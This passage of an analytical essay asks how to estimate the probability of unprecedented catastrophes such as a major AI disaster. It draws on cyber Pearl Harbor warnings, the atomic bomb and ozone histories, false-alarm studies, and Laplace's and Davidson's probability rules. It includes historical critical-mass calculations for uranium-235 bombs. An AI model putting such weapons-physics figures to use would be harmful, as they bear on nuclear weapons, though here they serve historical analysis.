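The Ukrainian blackouts were sudden and affected physical equipment, but they were short because engineers could restore power by hand at the substations. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released through a Ukrainian accounting program, did far more damage. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, although most of the harm was to data and business. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline reached only its office computers. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and petrol stations ran dry partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

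None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone directly. Deaths linked to hacking have been rare and hard to attribute. In June 2024 ransomware disabled a company that tested blood for several London hospitals, and one hospital trust later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

The officials were therefore right that hackers could turn off the power and that states would attack civilian companies. Smith was right about the catastrophe but wrong about this. He had argued that viruses made poor weapons because nobody could aim them and they might infect the attacker's own side. He also thought that probably no one would notice a few extra viruses in a war. NotPetya did spread to Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft, but the risk of infecting their own side had not stopped Russian officers from releasing it.

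RAND's researchers did better than either. In 1996, Molander and colleagues listed disinformation among the dangers and warned that attacks would blur the line between war and crime. Both warnings describe the following decades well, but the "cyber Pearl Harbor" slogan, with its image of a sudden raid, left them out.

Lawson and Middleton argue in *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (C4ISRNET, 2019) that this omission did real harm. They quote James Lewis, a Washington security analyst, who said the United States had built a "cyber Maginot Line" by concentrating on infrastructure, a reference to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Russia's election operation did bypass those infrastructure defenses, but it is less clear that it succeeded because of worry about power stations. The government had noticed the threat but failed to get the right people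 to act on it. When the FBI telephoned the Democratic National Committee in September 2015 to warn of an intrusion, the technician who took the call was not sure the caller was really from the FBI.

### Thirty years without the event

Gorelick's forecast that the attack would come "at some point" cannot be refuted, because the attack could always come later. But we can use the record to test how urgent the danger was. If the yearly chance of a cyber Pearl Harbor had been 10%, the probability of thirty years without one would have been only about 4%, compared with 74% if the yearly chance had been 1%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that an attack was imminent, but weak evidence against a yearly chance of 1%, which would still make an attack within a century more likely than not.

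Panetta's warnings were among the urgent ones. He told senators in June 2012 that the ability to paralyse the country "is there now" and that there was "a high risk". He may have been right about the ability, as the Volt Typhoon intrusions later suggested, but the absence of such an attack since 2012 counts against his claim that the risk was high.

Officials who warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" were repeating one prediction, often in one another's words. Its failure to come true so far therefore counts as one false alarm in a reference class, and a sceptic who counted each warning separately would wrongly get dozens.

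### Defence, deterrence or difficulty

Thirty years without a cyber Pearl Harbor are a better guide to the future if whatever prevented one is still in place. The warnings may have led companies and governments to defend themselves in time, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. Perera thought this arguable and believed that the country had become more secure. But hackers still got into the personnel office, the Justice Department and a leading security company, which is evidence against this being the full explanation. The American government also did not impose cybersecurity rules on pipelines until Colonial had shut down, after 25 years of warnings.

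Deterrence explains more. Perera argued that no state would attempt such an attack outside a wider conflict, because it could expect furious retaliation. The SolarWinds affair supports him. Healey (2022), in *Preparing for Inevitable Cyber Surprise*, notes that about 18,000 organisations had downloaded the corrupted update, and that with a little more work the Russians could have wiped their data. They spied on about 110 of them instead. The defences had failed, so the organisations kept their data because the attackers did not want to destroy it.

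Healey, a former White House cyber official, still worries about a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He argues that the decades since the Cold War may have passed without one because they were fairly peaceful, and that states might behave very differently in a desperate crisis. He calls assuming otherwise "a very 1914 kind of argument". Computers also control far more pumps, dams and power stations than they did in 1991, so the same attack could now do more physical harm.

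Six weeks after Healey published this, Russia invaded Ukraine. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled a satellite network used by the Ukrainian army, much as he had expected. They then attacked public services and energy companies more often than military targets, according to a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. But missiles and drones did far more damage to Ukraine's power stations. Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities, so fear of Ukrainian retaliation cannot explain why its hackers did less damage.

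The United States had its own test of these warnings in 2026, when it was fighting Iran, as RAND's players had imagined. Lawson (2026) judged in *The Day After 2* that, by October, cyberattacks had been the least effective of Iran's responses.

Both wars suggest that lasting physical damage is hard to cause with a cyberattack, at least against defenders who expect one. Attackers need detailed knowledge of the equipment, and engineers can often repair or bypass what the attackers break. Neither war shows what China or Russia could do to an unprepared country in the first hours of a larger conflict.

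The most likely explanation is that states that could do serious damage have had good reasons not to, while criminals and terrorists, who are harder to deter, have lacked the skill. RAND's researchers expected the low cost of computers to put such attacks within reach of small groups. This has been their biggest mistake so far, though it may not remain one. If AI gave small groups the skill of a state's hackers, the past thirty years would be a much poorer guide. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026 has made that possibility a practical concern.

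### Two lessons from September 2001

People who warn about AI often appeal to another surprise, the attacks of 11 September 2001. The official commission blamed the attacks partly on a failure of imagination. Some officials had thought of terrorists using airliners as weapons, but nobody had worked out what the signs would be or prepared a defence. The commission wanted the government to think through such attacks routinely.

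The House Intelligence Committee's review of the commission's report, released on 31 August 2026, applied this lesson to AI. It quoted Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, who had testified that AI was advancing faster than institutions were adapting and that private companies held the most important information about it. Philip Bobbitt, a former White House official who says he predicted the 2001 attacks, wrote in September that the country was again failing to prepare. He feared an AI-designed cyberattack on infrastructure and an AI-designed pathogen.

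Lawson (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI*. He argues that American security officials in the late 1990s were already imagining cyberattacks and germ weapons, and he blames "over active imaginations" for producing so many exotic threats that officials did not know where to look. The hijackers of 2001 needed only knives and airline tickets. Lawson had seen this focus on exotic threats himself in 1999, as an intern compiling reports on Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway but failed in its attempts to use anthrax.

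Lawson is right about what officials feared, but those fears did not necessarily draw their attention away from al-Qaeda. The CIA had run a unit devoted to Osama bin Laden since 1996, and in August 2001 it told President George W. Bush that bin Laden was determined to strike inside the United States. Clarke, who wrote the fifteen-minute cyberwar scenario, had also pressed two presidents to take al-Qaeda more seriously, so at least in his case, worrying about cyberattacks did not prevent him from seeing the terrorist threat.

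A simpler explanation is that agencies did not share what they knew. The CIA learned that two of the future hijackers could enter the country and was slow to tell the FBI. A May 2026 paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, attributes this to legal and cultural barriers between foreign intelligence and domestic police. Neither more imagination nor less fear about computers would have removed these barriers. Buchanan also spoke in his testimony of information scattered between institutions, and that point supports making AI companies report what they find, whether or not a catastrophe is near.

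Neither slogan is a good argument about AI, because anyone can call the neglect of their favourite danger a failure of imagination, or somebody else's danger a distraction, whether or not the danger is real.

### The AI companies' "day after"

Lawson's October essay compares these warnings with a report by the news site Axios that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe. The companies thought the catastrophe would probably be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water, and they were hurrying to brief members of Congress. Lawson calls this the old cyber script, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the disaster unless fear makes it act sooner. Journalists then treat the rehearsal as a sign of danger. He traces the name "the day after" to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film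 about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched, and then to RAND's exercises.

He accepts that planning for disasters is sensible, and he is right to warn about rehearsals. Acting out a catastrophe doesn't teach a company how likely it is, just as it didn't teach RAND's players in 1995. He is also right that the companies want something from Congress. But people facing a real danger would also rehearse for it and lobby about it, so the resemblance to earlier warnings is weak evidence that this one is false. Stronger evidence would have to address what held attackers back before and whether AI is changing that.

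Unlike the usual warnings, the companies' warning also came with a timeframe. Gorelick had said "at some point", but Axios reported that the companies expected the attack within six to twelve months. If nothing like it has happened by October 2027, they will have been wrong, unless someone can show that their preparations prevented it.

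## Which warnings of a danger without precedent proved right?

Some warnings of unprecedented dangers have come true. Physicists described a workable atomic bomb five years before anyone exploded one, and chemists warned that spray cans would damage the ozone layer eleven years before British scientists reported a hole in it. In both cases, sceptics could correctly reply that nothing like it had ever happened. We can learn from these cases what counts as good evidence for an unprecedented danger, but we can't infer from two successes how often such warnings are right.

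### From "moonshine" to a chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy by splitting atoms. *MARSH OF SCIENCE* (1933), a short report in New Zealand's Evening Star, says he described such hopes as "moonshine" and said experiments had proved it. But he had limited the remark to the methods and knowledge of the day, and he was right about those. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so nearly all the protons missed, and the apparatus used far more energy than the few hits released.

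Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech and thought of another method. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his idea to 12 September. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If a neutron could split some element's nucleus and release two more neutrons, those could split two more nuclei, whose neutrons could split four, and so on. About eighty doublings would reach every atom in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard now had an idea of how an atomic bomb, which H. G. Wells had already put in a novel, might work.

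Leo Szilard had not found an element that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He first tried beryllium, and the experiments failed, as a colleague recalled in an interview for Web of Stories. By 1936 he had still persuaded the British authorities to keep his patent secret because it might be used in explosives, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological progress. He turned out to be right, but people had good reason to doubt him then because there was little evidence.

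The evidence changed in December 1938, when chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard's warning then reached Enrico Fermi, a leading expert on neutrons, who answered "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, Fermi explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Isidor Rabi, the physicist who had carried the message, objected that 10% was not remote. They disagreed about what a 10% chance justified, not about the physics. Within months, several laboratories showed that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons, and in December 1942 Fermi ran the first chain reaction.

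### The memorandum of 1940

Most physicists thought that making a bomb from a chain reaction would take tons of uranium, which nobody had, but according to Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*, no one had calculated the amount. Two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham did so in early 1940.

*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* accepted the main arguments against a bomb made of ordinary uranium. More than 99% of ordinary uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons. Mixing in water slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting the rare uranium-235. But slow neutrons take about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach the next nucleus, so the bomb would blow itself apart before it had released much more energy than ordinary explosive. These arguments did not apply to nearly pure uranium-235, which fast neutrons could split.

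Frisch and Peierls then estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface to sustain a chain reaction. They estimated that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres through uranium-235 before splitting a nucleus, and calculated that a sphere would sustain the reaction once its radius reached 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. Such a sphere has a volume of about 39 cubic centimetres and, at 15 grams per cubic centimetre, weighs about 600 grams. A five-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite.

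Frisch and Peierls admitted that they had no direct experiments to rely on, "since nobody has ever built a super-bomb yet". But they identified the critical size as the one real uncertainty and pointed out that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle it.

Their figure of 600 grams was far too low. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, some 77 times higher, and explains that Frisch and Peierls had overestimated how readily a neutron splits a nucleus. Since a sphere's mass grows with the cube of its radius, a fourfold error in the radius accounts for most of the difference. Reed still judged their analysis "fundamentally sound" in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). Others soon corrected the number. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) records an American estimate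 of 2 to 100 kilograms in November 1941 and one of about 60 kilograms by March 1943. Their conclusion still held because an aircraft can carry 46 kilograms of uranium as easily as 600 grams.

Some sceptics never did this calculation carefully. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) reports that Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's wartime uranium project, did not believe the news of Hiroshima because he could not imagine that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. His colleague Otto Hahn asked why he used to say a bomb needed 50 kilograms.

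Frisch and Peierls were right that an atomic bomb could be built, but they feared Germany would build one, and it never came close. They also recommended that Britain start work on its own bomb as a deterrent. Their memorandum led to a British committee whose report influenced the American programme, so it helped bring about the weapon it warned of.

### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy part of it. Manufacturers liked these gases for spray cans and refrigerators because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, Molina and Rowland realised, nothing in the lower atmosphere would remove them. They would drift upwards until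 ultraviolet light broke them apart and released chlorine, which would then react with ozone (O₃) and with single oxygen atoms:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged at the end, so it can start again, and a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had observed any loss of ozone in 1974, but there was already evidence for much of the argument that CFCs would destroy it. The British scientist James Lovelock had found CFCs in the air all the way to the Antarctic, and chemists had measured the reactions in laboratories. The manufacturers, led by the American company DuPont, replied that this was an unproven hypothesis and that governments should wait for evidence of damage. Other sceptics pointed out that volcanoes and sea spray release far more chlorine than industry does. But most of that chlorine dissolves in water, and rain washes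 it out before it can reach the ozone layer.

The theory could be tested before the damage appeared. If it was right, the upper atmosphere had to contain chlorine monoxide (ClO), the product of the first reaction, and balloon instruments found it there in 1976. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans two years later.

Scientists were much less successful at predicting how much ozone would disappear. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979, and only 2% to 4% in 1984. A sceptic in 1984 could fairly have said that the danger was shrinking as the science improved.

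In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this. Molina and Rowland had left out the ice clouds that form over Antarctica in winter. Chlorine compounds react on these clouds and turn into forms that attack ozone when the sun returns. Measurements from aircraft in 1987 confirmed that ozone was disappearing where chlorine monoxide was abundant, and governments agreed that September to cut production of CFCs.

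Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, although the worst damage came earlier than they expected and in a place they had not singled out. Waiting for damage, as DuPont had wanted, was a poor rule for CFCs because they stay in the air for decades, so a hole in the ozone layer still opens over Antarctica every spring.

### How often technology jumps

Anyone who judged only by the history of explosives would not have expected the atomic bomb. AI Impacts has tried to find out how often technology makes such sudden jumps. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers collected about ninety suggestions of sudden progress, partly by asking on social media and offering a bounty, and then looked for historical data on the most promising ones. This gave them 38 trends, including building height and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

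They measured each discontinuity, a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted, by the time the trend would have needed to get there:

jump in years = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is equal to 95 years of progress at that rate.

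*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the power of explosives per kilogram, relative to TNT, rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500. That 2,250-fold increase is about eleven more doublings, which would have taken roughly 5,600 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and estimates about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

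AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that 20 of the 38 trends it examined had at least one jump of more than ten years' progress, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Some of those trends were too erratic for a jump to mean much, but 12 of the 38 (32%) had a clear break of more than a hundred years' progress.

That is not a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts instead from a list of fifty technologies and guesses that about four of them, or 8%, would show a large, clear jump. The chance of a jump also depends on the period considered, and some of AI Impacts' trends cover thousands of years. Grace puts the average at 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per trend in any decade.

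The size of a jump also depends on what one measures. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 2014 dollars, while the same explosive power from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, excluding development costs. The bomb therefore apparently brought no advance in power per dollar, despite an enormous one in power per kilogram. Slow earlier progress also makes a jump measure larger. The Eiffel Tower's height counted as about 10,000 years of progress at the previous rate because nobody had built anything much taller than the pyramids for more than four thousand years.

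Most of the jumps in the survey, including a bridge in New York and a material that conducts electricity without resistance, endangered nobody. Gases that factories had been producing in steadily growing amounts, without any technological jump, did endanger the ozone layer. How suddenly a technology advances is therefore poor evidence of whether it is dangerous, unless somebody can explain how the harm would follow.

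Frisch and Peierls knew in 1940 that the limit on earlier explosives came from chemistry and would not apply to an atomic bomb. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* attributes the size of the jump in explosive power to the move from chemical to nuclear energy, with nothing in between.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Regulators have their own version of this dispute, in which critics accuse them of acting on dangers that turn out to be imaginary. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 such accusations for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four cases passed:

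| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm on which no regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms led to a swine flu vaccination campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

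Their result depends heavily on how they sorted the cases. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it doesn't count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. The 32 uncertain cases, which include mobile phones, don't count either. Without them, there are 28 real risks and 4 false alarms, so 12.5% of the alarms were false. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, the figure would be 36 out of 64, or 56%.

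The "real" category is also broad, because it requires a hazard and exposure to it but not harm on the scale people feared. Acid rain counts as real because it damaged some sensitive forests, although an official American review found no known damage to most others. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

Even if all 88 cases were sorted correctly, they would not show how often warnings are false, because they came from people who were collecting false alarms. The review is better evidence that those critics were often wrong. One of their books, published in 1994, listed the destruction of the ozone layer as a false alarm.

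### Lists of failed dooms

Similar lists are now popular with people who think fears of AI are empty. James Lewis, the analyst who complained of a "cyber Maginot Line", gives one in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for CSIS, a Washington think tank. He calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. His examples include a magazine's announcement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine, and claims in the early 1970s that the Earth, which now supports more than eight billion people, could not support four billion.

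A list of failed prophecies of doom tends to leave out warnings that came true, because people remember those events as history rather than as prophecies. Lewis treats nuclear war as a real danger but sets it apart as the one exception, so it doesn't count against the record of failed prophecies. Because of the preparedness paradox, people also forget warnings that averted a disaster, or count them as failures. Even the famine predictions are doubtful examples of failure, since plant breeders were developing high-yield wheat and rice partly because they feared famine too.

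Lewis also includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, which he counts as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million. But that is the official count, and the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. The forecaster predicted a pandemic just before one began and was wrong about the deaths by perhaps a factor of two, which is better than Frisch and Peierls did with their estimate of 600 grams.

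A list of only the warnings that proved wrong would look much the same whether one warning in a hundred came true or fifty did, so even a long list is very weak evidence of how often such warnings come true. Choosing the atomic bomb and the ozone layer as examples because those warnings came true biases the sample in the other direction. A fair count would have to collect the warnings before anyone knew how they turned out.

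### Mechanism, number and test

By the time governments acted on the bomb and ozone warnings, each had a mechanism that critics could check step by step, a quantity that others could calculate for themselves, and a test that did not require waiting for the disaster. The officials who warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" offered little to calculate and no such test. But the millennium bug had a clear mechanism and easy tests, and the forecasts that it would cause general collapse were still wrong.

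In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu that resembled the 1918 virus, and one of them died. Experts believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and the two previous pandemics had killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign because of reports linking the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. By then about 40 million people had received the vaccine.

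Early tests had been reassuring. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and monkeys in an American study became only mildly ill. But even in 1918 the great majority of people who caught the flu survived, so a test on six people could not show whether the new strain would kill one person in fifty or almost nobody.

Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not do so in people. The rat experiment was misleading because it did not test the doubtful assumption that the same effect would occur in humans. The balloon flights of 1976 were better evidence because they looked for chlorine monoxide in the upper atmosphere itself, where it had to be if the theory was right.

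Insisting on all three features would have meant ignoring Szilard until 1939. That might not have done much harm, since he wanted only secrecy for a patent from the British authorities in the 1930s, which took them little effort to provide. Larger measures need better evidence, but they can be taken in stages. In 1976 one member of the vaccine committee suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought that too many people might die before the vaccine reached them, which was a reasonable fear about a disease that spreads in weeks. There was more time to act on CFCs, and the United States began with spray cans, which had cheap substitutes, and left refrigerators alone until the evidence was stronger.

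## How do you put a probability on something that has never happened?

The simplest way to estimate the chance of an event is to divide the number of times it has happened by the number of times it could have happened. This method always gives zero for an event that has never happened, so it would have put the chance of a nuclear explosion at zero on 15 July 1945, the day before the first one. Better methods start from either the time that has passed without the event or a calculation of how the event would have to come about.

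### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the best-known rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance, p, of rising each day, and that before looking at the record we should think every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely.

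Textbooks usually derive the rule with calculus, but Neyman's *An elegant proof of Laplace's rule of succession* (2020) does without it by treating p as one random number among many. For an event that has never happened, the argument goes like this:

1. Pick a random number between 0 and 1, and let this be p, the event's yearly chance.
2. Pick another random number for each year. If it is below p, the event happens that year.
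3. After n years without the event, every yearly number has been above p, so p is the lowest of n + 1 numbers.
4. The event happens next year only if the next number is below p, which would make it the lowest of n + 2 numbers.
5. The next number is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the order, so the chance that it is the lowest is 1/(n + 2).

If an event has happened s times in n years, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of it happening next year at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For an event that has never happened, that is 1 in 3 after one year and 1 in 100 after 98. The estimate never reaches zero because the rule adds two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without.

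After thirty years without a "cyber Pearl Harbor", the rule gives a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of one in the next year. After n years without an attack, the chance of getting through the next m years without one is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the next ten years that is 31/41, which leaves a 24% chance of an attack.

Laplace knew that his rule was for people who had no other information. He used five thousand years of sunrises to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise tomorrow, and added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident than that.

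### The rule of three

Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a series of operations without a death does not mean the risk is zero. If nothing has gone wrong in n operations, and n is more than 30, the risk could still be as high as about 3/n. After 1,500 safe operations, for example, it could be as high as about 1 in 500.

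The 3 comes from finding the largest risk that would not make the clean record surprising. If each operation has a chance p of going wrong, the chance that n in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if its chance is below 5%, so we solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

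This is an upper limit at 95% confidence, not a best guess. For a cyber Pearl Harbor, the limit is about 10% a year, three times Laplace's figure. Adding up these limits for several dangers gives too high a total because each one is pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this problem among the rule's main shortcomings.

### Seventy years or four

To apply either rule to an AI catastrophe, we have to choose when to start counting. Researchers usually date their field from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which gives 70 years without a catastrophe and a chance of 1 in 72, or 1.4%, for the next year. But we could equally start in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That gives four years and a chance of 1 in 6, or 17%.

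The table adds three dates that Davidson (2021) considered for a related question in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. The last column uses the exact formula because 3/n is a poor approximation for short records.

| Start of the record | Clean years | Chance next year | Chance within ten years | Upper limit for the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650: philosophers try to represent reasoning in symbols | 376 | 0.3% | 3% | 0.8% |
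| 1945: first digital computer | 81 | 1.2% | 11% | 4% |
| 1956: Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 1.4% | 12% | 4% |
| 2000: computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 26 | 3.6% | 27% | 11% |
| Late 2022: ChatGPT | 4 | 17% | 67% | 53% |

The rows all use the same facts about AI, but moving the start date from 1956 to 2022 makes the estimated probability of catastrophe twelve times higher. The rule would also give 17% to any other event that first became possible in late 2022 and has not happened yet. If someone listed seven such AI disasters, at most one of which could happen, the rule would give them a combined probability of 117%, when the total cannot exceed 100%.

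Those who start in 2022 can argue that earlier systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the lack of one before then is not reassuring. Those who start in 1956 can answer that warnings about AI are nearly that old, and that the decades without a catastrophe should count against those warnings. They disagree about which years were dangerous, and the rule cannot settle that because we have to decide which years to count before we can use it.

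Laplace also assumed that the event is possible, so his rule makes it almost certain over a long enough period. In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative that allows for the possibility that the event never happens at all (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau give the historical context in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). Suppose we begin with even odds that an AI catastrophe is impossible, and otherwise follow Laplace. The chance for next year then falls from 17% to about 3% if the record starts in 2022, and from 1.4% to about 0.02% if it starts in 1956. The estimate therefore also depends heavily on whether we assume a catastrophe might be impossible, and a few decades without one are little help in choosing that assumption.

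### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Building AGI is a different event from a catastrophe, but it had also never happened. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly news of how much research people had done and whether they had succeeded. He asked what that person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

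Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten, and ambitious research almost never goes that fast. Replying to readers in *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he traced the problem to the rule giving the first trial a 50% chance of success whether a trial lasts a day or thirty years.

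His remedy was to replace the 50% with a figure drawn from experience of similar projects. If the first year has a chance of 1/N, then in the simplest version of his method the chance after n years of failure is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson preferred an N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central value, and he reached this range by comparing several reference classes:

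- He listed eleven ambitious technologies and scientific goals that researchers had achieved, and found that they took a median of 75 years. He then allowed for the failures missing from the list.
- He assumed that two developments in history had transformed work and society as AGI might, which suggested a yearly chance below 1 in 130.
- Well-known mathematical conjectures had been solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, though he doubted that they were much like AGI.

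With N at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to about 4%. The starting date also matters much less, because a few decades make little difference to a number that already includes 300. For a catastrophe with the same first-year chance, a record starting in 1956 would give 1 in 370 for next year, and one starting in 2022 would give 1 in 304, which is about a fifth higher instead of twelve times as high.

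The result now depends mostly on the 300, however, which came from a study of inventions. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe would require a different set of past cases, and people disagree about which ones to use. Davidson called his own arguments for the range fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. But his method turns a dispute about a starting date into one about how often similar things have happened, and people can at least collect evidence on that.

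Instead of counting only years, Davidson also tried counting researchers' work and the computing power used to train AI systems. Both were growing quickly, so under these measures each calendar year contains more attempts than the last. His central estimate for 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work, and 15% when he counted computing power. Combining the approaches gave him about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

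Davidson deliberately left out any evidence of how close researchers were to their goal, and acknowledged that some people would think this the most important evidence. The omission matters more in 2026 than it did in 2021, because AI systems can now do much more. He meant his figure only as a starting point, which people should adjust for what they know about AI itself.

### When the danger is growing

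The absence of past disasters is a poor guide to future risk if the danger has been increasing. Dan Geer, a computer security specialist, made this argument about a "digital Pearl Harbor" in a 2015 column for USENIX, an association of computing professionals. He was answering people who thought that "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now". He estimated that the number of connected machines was growing by about 35% a year, and argued that the number of ways they could fail together was growing too.

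Suppose a danger doubles every year. Next year carries more danger than all the earlier years combined, just as 16 is more than 1 + 2 + 4 + 8. However long the clean record is, it counts for less than a single trial at next year's level, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of more than 1 in 3 of disaster next year. That figure should not alarm anyone, because most of it comes from the rule's starting assumption of 50%, but the record has done very little to reduce it. If the danger grows by 35% a year instead, the whole record counts for slightly less than three years at next year's level.

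Davidson ran into the same problem when he tried starting his record in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always wanted to automate their work. Counting every year equally gave a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036. But a typical year in the Bronze Age brought much less technological progress than one in the twentieth century. When he weighted each year by its progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as 139 trials, and the estimate rose to 3%.

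Geer also described a near miss. On 18 September 2001 a virus called Nimda began spreading across the internet in five ways, leaving each infected computer open to further attacks. An older virus, which made computers repeatedly dial the American emergency number 911, was still available online. Anyone combining the two could have blocked emergency calls across the country a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, and he thought only luck had prevented it. He concluded that a day without a disaster does not make a disaster less likely. That goes too far, because if the danger is steady, each quiet day is slight evidence that the danger is small. But near misses are also evidence, and a record that counts only disasters omits them.

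AI has clearly become more capable of harm since 1956, when no computer could have hurt many people whatever its programmers did. But the danger won't necessarily keep growing. Flying became much safer as air traffic increased, because engineers learned from accidents. To estimate the risk from AI's clean record, we would need to know how quickly the systems have become more dangerous and how quickly people have learned to control them, and neither rule provides those rates.

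### Records that only survivors can read

Nobody will ever find human extinction in the historical record, because there would be no one left to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes the most destructive kinds of event look rarer than they are. ("Anthropic" here means "to do with human existence" and has no connection with the AI company.)

Their main example is a supervolcano. Suppose 200 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of an eruption, and an eruption ends all life nine times out of ten. A hundred planets have no eruption, and ten of the other hundred survive one. If the inhabitants of the 110 surviving planets compare their records, they will find eruptions on ten of them, or about 9%. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, was 5.5 times as high.

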